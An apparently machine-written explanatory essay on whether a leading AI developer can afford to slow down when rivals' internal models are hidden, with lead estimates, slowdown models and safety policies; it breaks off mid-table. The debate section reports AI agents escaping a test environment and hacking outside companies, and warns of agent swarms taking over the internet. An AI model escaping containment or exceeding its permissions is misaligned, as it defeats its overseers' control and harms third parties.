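# Uncertainty about rivals' progress and whether a leading AI developer dares to slow down

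## Background: leads, hidden models and the slowdown debate of 2026

The company with the most advanced AI system can slow down for a while and still be ahead, which its competitors cannot do. It could use the extra months for safety work, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, securing them against theft and misuse, and training them to do what their developers intend, known as alignment. But the company does not know how many months it has. It can try the models its competitors sell, but not those they have trained and kept private, and one of those may already be as good as its own.

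The *leader* is the developer or country with the best AI system, counting unreleased ones. A *rival* is any developer or country that could overtake the leader. The *lead* is the number of months a rival would need to reach the leader's present level. An *internal model* is one that a company has trained, and may be using, but has not released. Because internal models count, a developer can be the leader without knowing it, or wrongly believe that it leads.

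A *slowdown* is a deliberate cut in the rate at which a developer raises its models' capabilities, including a delay or a pause. *Pacing*, a term the industry adopted in 2026, means limiting the rate of progress, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes pacing as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm the result. He expects that progress will still seem fast.

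The size of a leading developer's lead limits how much it can slow down without falling behind. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and halves its speed, while its closest rival continues at the leader's former speed. The rival draws level after twelve months. In that year the leader makes six months' worth of progress, so it has six more months for safety work than it would have had at full speed. A single six-month pause would give it the same extra time, but any longer delay would put it behind. If the lead was really two months, the rival would draw level after four months of the leader working at half speed, and if the rival kept its new model internal, the leader might not find out until later still.

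Amodei applies the same limit to countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that US companies' lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, limits how much democracies can slow down. Chinese projects that did not slow down, he argues, would pull ahead of anyone who slowed by more than that lead.

### One lead, several sizes

Outsiders can measure a developer's lead most easily by comparing released models. Testing firms run the models on sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and combine the results into one score, called a capability index. On 27 October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second with 57.

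That order lasted a day. On 28 October Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), although Google had opened it only to selected users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows that by 17 November Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second, five points above its predecessor. Anthropic had regained first place within three weeks of losing it to Google. Google's next model followed a day later and came third with 61. It was Google's fourth release in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

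Even among released models, which one leads depends on who is measuring. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed that model five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads by 166 points to 164 on the index kept by the research group Epoch AI, but that Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 when only software engineering counts. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. For a leader worried about rivals that automate AI research, a gap in software engineering may matter more than a gap in the average.

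Changing the test can also suddenly open or close a gap. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google's model of that name had tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points on the firm's index. Four weeks later, GPT-6 Astra led by 57 points to 50 because the firm had replaced some of the tasks in the index.

Whether a leader can slow down without being overtaken depends on its lead in internal models, which no public index measures. Argon shows how much that lead can differ from the public one. Before Argon appeared, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a large proprietary model, only models of its lighter Flash class. In late September its Gemini 3.8 Flash trailed GPT-6 Astra by 12 points, which made Google look well behind. Argon closed that gap, which Google had been narrowing out of public view for some time. Axios' *AI labs face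 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts a similar surprise in April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

A developer can also be ahead in computing power, the specialised chips that companies use to train models, run experiments and serve customers. This kind of lead is a better guide to next year's models than to today's. A company with a mediocre model and a very large stock of chips may be a more dangerous rival than one with a good model and few chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

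Finally, two developers can have equally good models on the day of comparison while one is improving much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed figures that OpenAI published in November on how well its models predict text. They found that this measure had been improving about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. A rival that knew only OpenAI's position at the start of the year and assumed the old speed would have badly underestimated its position at the end.

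So a developer can be first in released models, second in internal ones and third in chips, while losing ground to a rival that nobody ranks. Public scores also don't convert directly into months of lead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but nothing in the autumn's rankings suggests that any American company was a year ahead of the next.

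### Why self-improving AI raises the stakes

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems speeding up the development of their successors. A model that writes research code, runs experiments and finds better training methods helps to produce a better model, which then does the same work faster. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code. Amodei goes further and says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. The code figure supports that claim only weakly, because writing code is just one part of research. A company whose models write most of its code may still have to wait for chips, or for people to decide what to try next.

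If Amodei is right, though, a small lead matters more than it used to, and misjudging it does more harm. As the field speeds up, a three-month lead means a larger difference in ability. Leads also become less stable. If a rival is three months behind and its internal models become good enough at research to double its speed, it catches up with the leader in three months, or in two if the leader has meanwhile halved its own speed. Because the acceleration begins with models that outsiders have never used, the leader may see nothing unusual until most of that time has passed.

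The same process is also the main reason for wanting to slow down. Kaplan argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because alignment is still so uncertain. A leader therefore faces the strongest pressure to keep going at about the time it has the most reason to stop and check.

### The slowdown debate from June to December 2026

For years, calls to slow down had come mostly from academics, industry critics and local opponents of data centres, but in 2026 the companies began to make them too. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

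A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world may need the option to buy time. They added that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...", and that nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to control the pace of the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

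The letter's site listed 1,171 signers at first, Fortune (2026) soon reported more than 1,200, and the software developer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Who signed mattered more than how many did. The signers included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division; and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety and alignment. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else knows. The letter achieved some of this, because senior people at rival companies could now be sure that their counterparts also saw a possible need to coordinate. But they could not learn from the signatures how good their counterparts' internal models were.

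In August, M.G. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that frontier AI development seemed partly paused. OpenAI and Anthropic had each held models back, and OpenAI had stopped some development while it worked on safety problems, but there was no formal agreement to slow down. Siegler also noted that cynics might suspect the companies of wanting to shut out newcomers or rein in their spending, or of having run out of computing capacity. Neither outsiders nor rivals could easily tell these explanations apart.

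In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: the acceleration since the summer and the Hugging Face incident. He warned that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

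Berkowitz reports that the endorsements arrived within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, their calls were a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season ploy. This was a fair test of sincerity, but Sacks left out the difficulty that the July letter had described, which is that a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

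On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees all three. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The auditors report to the company's own board, so rivals learn nothing from them about the size of the company's lead.

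Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and three of Google's four new models all came out after the accord, so a developer watching its rivals that autumn had little visible reason to think they were slowing. The releases do not prove that anyone broke a promise, because pacing in Amodei's sense allows for continued progress and the companies had not agreed on a speed.

In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable but maintained that it needed to slow down. He outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and listed first steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. He also conceded that, although a company in front has more power to pull others towards good practice, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

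The companies then began to disclose some of what they had kept hidden. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the OpenAI measurements that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed. Pachocki admitted that the measurements gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage. Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve.

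### Three answers

By the end of 2026 there were three answers to the leader's problem. The first, *precautionary racing*, is to keep going at full speed, because the lead may be smaller than it looks and being overtaken would be very damaging. The second is for the leader to slow down alone, accepting some risk of being overtaken to gain time to make its systems safe. The third is for the leader to slow down only once its rivals disclose how far they have come and slow down too.

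The choice between them depends a good deal on what a developer can find out about a rival's unreleased models, and on whether leaders tend to think their rivals are closer than they are. It is unclear whether better information would help, since a company that learns it is narrowly behind may decide to take more risks. It also matters whether rivals ease off or use the opening when they see a leader slow down. If developers are to exchange information first, someone has to be able to check that it is true.

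## The case for not slowing down while rivals' progress is hidden

A leader can make two mistakes. It can slow down for longer than its lead lasts and lose first place, or it can keep racing when it has months to spare and miss the chance to do more safety work. Precautionary racing rests on the claim that the first mistake is far worse, because the leader may never regain first place. A leader that cannot see its rivals' internal models should therefore act on a pessimistic estimate of its lead, and if it knows too little to rule out a close rival, it should not slow down at all.

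Recursive self-improvement might make the loss of a lead permanent, since a rival that moves ahead can use its better models to pull further away, even if the former leader is working at full speed. The loss might also be permanent for political reasons. Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* quotes Amodei's argument that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there is often a limit to how inhumane those people are willing to be. An autocracy that could give its orders to AI systems would no longer have that limit, and its subjects might find it extremely hard to reform or overthrow.

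Racing for too long looks easier to correct than slowing down too early. A leader that keeps going this month can still slow down next month, when it may know more about its rivals, but it cannot easily win back months of lead it used up by slowing down. So someone who thinks a slowdown is valuable may still want to put it off. But the same reasoning will apply next month unless the leader has learned something by then.

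### A worked example

How much a leader should shorten a slowdown because of uncertainty depends on the stakes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each month of slowdown lets the leader do safety work worth 1 unit to it, and that it loses 60 units if a rival overtakes it. The slowdown can last at most 12 months. For simplicity, the leader stops completely while its rival carries on, so each month of slowdown shortens the lead by a month.

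The leader's best guess is that it is 6 months ahead. If it were certain of this, it would stop for just under 6 months. But it is unsure, and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 6 months. There is about a two-in-three chance that the true lead is within one standard deviation of the best guess, which means between 5 and 7 months if the standard deviation is 1 month, and between 3 and 9 months if it is 3.

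A slowdown of *s* months then has an expected value of

*s* − 60 × (probability that the lead is shorter than *s*)

To find the best *s*, imagine the leader deciding whether to add a little more time. An extra month brings in 1 unit. It also brings some chance that the lead runs out during that very month, which would cost 60. That chance, per month, is the probability density of the lead at *s*, or the height of the bell curve at that point. The leader should keep extending the slowdown while the gain is larger than the expected loss, and stop when they are equal:

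monthly benefit = cost of being overtaken × probability density of the lead at *s*

With these numbers, the leader should end its slowdown where the density reaches 1/60, or about 1.7% per month. If the standard deviation is 1 month, the best slowdown is about 3.5 months, which leaves about 2.5 months of the expected 6-month lead as a safety margin. The chance that a rival overtakes the leader is then about 0.6%.

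If the standard deviation is 3 months, the curve is lower in the middle but much higher at the edges. Its height at zero is 1.8% per month, so the expected loss starts at 60 × 0.018, or 1.08 units a month, which is more than the gain of 1. The expected loss rises until the sixth month, then falls only because a rival has probably already overtaken the leader. It stays above 1 for all twelve months, so the best slowdown is zero, even though the leader's best guess is still 6 months and only its confidence in that guess has fallen.

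If each month of slowdown is worth 2 units, the leader can accept a density of 1/30, which the wider curve reaches at about one month. The table also shows the results if being overtaken does less harm, or if the leader is further ahead.

| Best guess of the lead | Standard deviation | Value of a month of slowdown | Cost of being overtaken | Best slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 1 | 60 | about 3.5 months |
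| 6 months | 3 months | 1 | 60 | none |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 | 60 | about 1 month |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1 | 20 | about 1.8 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 1 | 60 | about 5.9 months |

The zero in the second row is sensitive to the assumed value of slowing down. If a month of slowdown were worth 1.1 units, a very short slowdown would be worthwhile. But with a standard deviation of 3 months, the best slowdown stays well below the estimated lead even under quite different assumptions. If each month were worth 4 units, it would still be only about two and a half months. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason for a leader to slow down for much less time than its estimated lead, but a weaker reason not to slow down at all.

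The example also assumes that the leader's best guess is right on average. If leaders tend to overestimate their rivals, as governments sometimes did in the Cold War, the true lead is usually longer than the guess, and adding a safety margin double-counts their fear of rivals.

### Who argues this

Anthropic has publicly argued much of this case, although it also wants a slowdown. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, says that one company could pause immediately, but that this would achieve much less than a joint pause. It would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. The essay also warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

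Anthropic argues that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A legal analysis in Lawfare agrees that a pause by a single company would accomplish little, but suggests that the responsible course may be for all frontier developers to stop and let safety research catch up. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the argument against pausing alone fundamentally wrong because it leaves out most of the other effects a pause might have.

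Amodei limits a slowdown among democracies to the length of their lead over China, which assumes they could use all of that lead. In the worked example, a leader that is unsure of its lead has to stop slowing down well before using it all. In June, David Sacks, the former Trump official, put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that too much regulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If the true lead had a two-in-three chance of being in that range, the example's other numbers would allow a slowdown of about four months.

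In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down by themselves. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, to discipline developers, and that he opposed a system of government approvals. His dare is compatible with his other position, although the two seem opposed, because if one American company slows down, its American competitors keep going and the country keeps its lead. A law that slowed them all would use up that lead. Fear of China is therefore a better argument against a long national slowdown than against a short one by a single company.

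A country could also try to lengthen its lead first and slow down afterwards. In May 2026, Anthropic called for tighter controls on Chinese developers' access to advanced chips and for action against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. It hoped that democracies could secure a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a neck-and-neck race. In the worked example, lengthening the lead from 6 to 12 months raises the best slowdown from zero to almost six months. But the leader has to keep racing while it builds the lead, and the safety work gets done only if the leader later uses some of that lead to slow down.

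Many people who make this argument stand to profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, addressed to Trump after the inauguration: "America Must Win the AI War." The argument may still be right, but a company's estimates of its lead, and of the consequences of losing it, come largely from people whose business would suffer in a slowdown, which is a reason to check them against outside estimates.

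### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies have also written this reasoning into their safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It committed to pause if its models reached a new level of capability before it had the right safeguards. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that there was always an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

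On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

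Competition was only part of the explanation. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but slower laboratory studies did not settle whether they were dangerous. The government had also moved slowly, and no single company could provide some of the safeguards that Anthropic might later need. For example, the research organisation RAND judged its own highest standard for protecting models from theft to be "currently not possible".

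Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to play down the danger of its own models. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last, but worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also say that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or it has a clear lead.

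An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to delay development in two cases. The first is when it has a clear lead, meaning that it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that comes with a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Anthropic will then delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but this commitment ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second case is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own protection is worse than theirs.

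Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold, and will have to use its best judgement. So if it is uncertain about rivals' progress, it is not obliged to delay, even if it is in fact far ahead. This permits precautionary racing unless the evidence shows that the conditions hold, but the rule is loose, because the company also writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

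OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to loosen safeguards. If another developer builds or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, say publicly that it is making the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A rumour about a rival's internal model would not be enough. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the policy, mentions only systems that a rival has released.

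When OpenAI does not know what its rivals have, its safeguards stay as they are, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay in the same situation. OpenAI's rule covers only how well it protects a dangerous model, while Anthropic's also covers how fast it builds one. Still, OpenAI's rule shows that a company can take its competitors into account without assuming the worst about them. However, if several companies each promise only to be somewhat safer than the most careless one, a single careless release could lower standards across the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's changes divided AI safety experts, and that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk.

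### If racing can also cause an irreversible loss

This argument assumes that racing, unlike slowing down, is a mistake the leader can correct later. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) deny this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They agree that a rival may overtake a country that slows down, but argue that racing increases two other dangers, war and loss of control over AI. AI systems are harder to count than missiles, so two governments can each believe they would win a conflict, and a government that fears a decisive disadvantage may strike before it is too late. Losing control of systems far more intelligent than people could be as irreversible as defeat by a rival. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043.

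Suppose that in the worked example, losing control of AI is as bad as being overtaken, a loss of 60 units. A month of slowdown is then worth 1 unit if its safety work lowers the chance of losing control by about 1.7 percentage points. If the work lowers that chance by 3.3 points, the month is worth 2 units, and even the very uncertain leader should slow down for about a month. The decision therefore depends on how much a month of safety work lowers the risk, however high the risk is to begin with.

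Amodei thinks extra time to study models has become much more useful. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers, and he compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He now considers models an almost endless source of insight into how AI can go wrong. If he is right, a refusal to slow down that was reasonable in 2023 may not be reasonable now.

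Defenders of racing make two different arguments. Sacks thinks the danger is small, and told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Anthropic thinks the danger is real but that one company's pause does little to reduce it. If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one runs the same risks with weaker safeguards, and the careful one may lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic's argument is better because it can be made without dismissing the risk, but it holds only if the company that takes over is more careless.

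### If the runner-up is no worse

If an equally careful competitor overtakes the leader, the leader loses sales, but the world may be little worse off. In the worked example, if the harm from being overtaken falls from 60 to 20, the leader with the wider uncertainty should slow down for almost two months. If it falls to 10, which is less than the value of twelve months of safety work, the leader should take all twelve months and accept that it will probably be overtaken.

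If one leading American company overtook another, the harm may well be relatively small. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top places in the autumn's rankings, and the heads of all three had endorsed pacing. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Each company may sincerely believe it is the most responsible, but they cannot all be right, so a leader's low opinion of the runner-up should not count for much without outside evidence.

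The usual reply is that the rival to fear is China. Most people at American companies would consider a future controlled by the Chinese Communist Party worse than one led by democracies, but they can still disagree about how much worse. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively suggests that a party made secure by superintelligent AI might allow somewhat more personal freedom than it does today. But it also notes that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly in power, and that central planning has tended to produce less innovation.

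The reply also holds only if China would use the opening. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke the competition it is meant to win. Someone who favors racing as a precaution would answer that a government's intentions are even harder to observe than its models. That is a fair point, but it also makes the argument impossible to refute with evidence, since if no racing is visible, it can always be said to be hidden.

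### If every rival reasons the same way

Suppose two developers are about equally good and neither can see the other's internal models. Each fears that it is only just ahead, or already behind, so both race, and neither gains on the other. If both slowed down by the same amount instead, their relative positions would be the same and both would have extra months for safety work. In the formula, the expected loss disappears when a rival matches the slowdown month for month, because the lead no longer shrinks.

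If Anthropic's competitors also adopt its rule on clear leads, the rule may not slow anyone, because a company has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is in front. Without that evidence, the real leader keeps going like everyone else, and its next release gives its rivals another reason to assume that it has something better in private.

Anthropic does not dispute this. It calls the situation a collective action problem, in which each company does what is sensible for itself and all of them end up worse off, and it argues that one company cannot solve the problem by leaving the race. This argument gives a leading developer reason not to slow down first, but also to work hard for an arrangement in which no developer has to. Williams and Freund write that if Anthropic believes only strong regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign for regulation more actively than it had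 by early 2026.

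## The case for the leader slowing down on its own

People who argue for racing assume that a rival's speed is fixed, whatever the leader does. If the rival moves fast partly because the leader does, slowing down shrinks the lead less than they expect. People who want the leader to slow down alone also argue that some races begin with a mistaken belief, that an AI disaster would hurt the leader whoever caused it, and that a company loses credibility if it warns of grave danger but waits for others to act.

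### How much of a rival's speed comes from the leader

A leader speeds up its rivals because they copy methods that it has shown to work and can distil the models it releases. Its success also helps them raise money. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic's stock-market launch in November raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, figures that any other developer can show to its own investors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field but doesn't estimate by how much.

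To see what number the argument needs, suppose that the leader and its rival normally progress at the same speed, and that a share *d* of the rival's progress depends on the leader's. If the leader halves its speed and *d* is one half, the rival slows by a quarter. For each month of progress that the leader gives up, its lead shrinks by only 1 − *d* months. The extra time it can gain before the rival draws level is therefore

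extra time = lead ÷ (1 − *d*)

| Share of the rival's progress that depends on the leader | Extra time from a 2-month lead | Extra time from a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 months | 6 months |
| 25% | 2.7 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 8 months | 24 months |
| 90% | 20 months | 60 months |

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. A leader that is six months ahead could get one year by itself if half of its rival's progress depended on the leader, and two years if three-quarters did. With a two-month lead, 83% of the rival's progress would have to depend on the leader for one year, and 92% for two. A short slowdown requires much less dependence. In the worked example, the leader that was too unsure of its lead to slow down at all should stop for about two months if *d* is one half.

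Nobody has measured *d*, but it is probably well below one half for any single American company. Three companies kept overtaking one another at the top in the autumn of 2026. If one of them had slowed down, the other two would still have released models for others to copy and results to impress investors. Chinese developers may depend heavily on the American companies as a group, so the argument supports a joint American slowdown better than a slowdown by one company.

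Copying the leader also helps a follower catch up but not pass, so the rival most likely to overtake a leader that slows down is the one that relies least on copying it. Companies should rely less on copying as their own models do more of their research.

A leader can also slow its rivals without slowing itself. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggests that developers publish less of the research that helps others. That would lengthen the lead, and the leader could spend the extra months on safety. But rivals would also know less about the leader's progress, and might race harder out of fear.

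### Races that begin with a mistaken belief

Grace also asks whether AI developers are in an arms race. She compares three games in which two players each decide whether to build a powerful technology. A player who builds loses 1 unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes all 10 of the other's units. In what she calls a suicide race, everyone loses 10 if anyone builds. In the third game, building brings a 50% chance of that loss, and if it doesn't happen, a lone builder takes the other's 10. The table gives one player's average result.

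| Game | Neither builds | This player alone builds | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of destruction | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

Building is better in the arms race and worse in the suicide race, whatever the other player does. In the third game, each player should copy the other, so a race starts only if one of them expects one. With Grace's numbers, the game is an arms race if the chance of destruction is below 45% and a suicide race if above 90%.

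She points out that the numbers are invented and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If destruction counted as a loss of 100 units and being beaten by the other player still counted as a loss of 10, building alone would be worthwhile only if the chance of destruction was below about 8%. Even then, a player whose opponent was certain to build should build too, unless the chance of destruction was above 90%. These games therefore support holding back when the rival might also hold back, but they give a leader little reason to do so when the rival is already racing.

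Grace models that case in more detail. In her example, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing catastrophe and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The opponent does no safety work and has a 5% chance of wasting even a safe AI. A cautious developer that works only on safety gives up a 50% chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work benefits the opponent.

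She finds that it should still go as slowly as possible. A rough calculation shows why. If catastrophe and mediocrity are both worth zero, racing loses about 16% of the value of the best future on average, while working only on safety loses about 12%. Racing is better if less than about 16% of the safety work reaches the opponent. A leader that was certain to win by racing would lose more by slowing down, so about a third of its safety work would have to reach the opponent to make slowing down the better choice. This argument for slowing down therefore depends on the leader sharing its safety methods and its rivals using them.

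The development of the atomic bomb shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can keep a race going. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared a German bomb, helped persuade the American government to begin work on one. Germany decided against a large programme in June 1942, six months before the Americans achieved their first chain reaction, but the Americans carried on. The Soviet Union, helped by spies in the American project, tested its own bomb in 1949.

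In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, worked on how to deter the Soviet Union, which American intelligence expected to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. A new estimate in 1961 put the number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about forty. Ellsberg came to see the race he had worked on as an illusion.

Haydn Belfield has drawn lessons for AI from both episodes. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, written for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he and a co-author urge governments to examine such claims dispassionately and to beware of "suboptimal arming", the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a build-up that poorly fits a country's actual security situation.

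But Szilard had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1939. The clearer mistake was to continue after that reason had gone, and a leader can avoid this only if it learns of the change in time. Governments have also underestimated their rivals, as when the United States expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build its bomb. Stopping doesn't always reassure a rival, either. When President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat and secretly built the largest such programme in history.

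American AI companies were visibly competing in 2026, whatever started the competition, so the possibility that no race exists matters more for China. Critics of Grace's essay add that chips keep improving during a slowdown, so progress may jump when work resumes. In her later article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) makes a different point against the arms race comparison, that the eventual winner may be the AI itself.

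### If the loser shares in the disaster

The loser of an ordinary arms race suffers because its rival wins, but if AI escapes human control, both countries suffer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when this shared risk would lead a selfish country to pause. In the model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing.

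Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1. A catastrophe means a loss of *C* for each country, whichever of them caused it. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

The country with greater capability is more likely to win, but a country that races against one that pauses gains a boost *B*. The frontrunner does better to pause, even though the laggard is racing, if

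*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* ÷ 0.15) × (*e*^*B* − 1) × (frontrunner's chance of losing if both race) − 1

So a leader should be more willing to stop if a catastrophe would be worse, if winning matters less, if racing adds less speed, or if it is further ahead. The next table applies the model's conditions to the case where the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and *B* is 1.5, one of the settings that Roussel and colleagues plot. A value of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

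| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both race | Frontrunner pauses if the laggard pauses | Frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses if the frontrunner pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* ≥ 1.6 | *C* ≥ 8.9 | *C* ≥ 1.6 |
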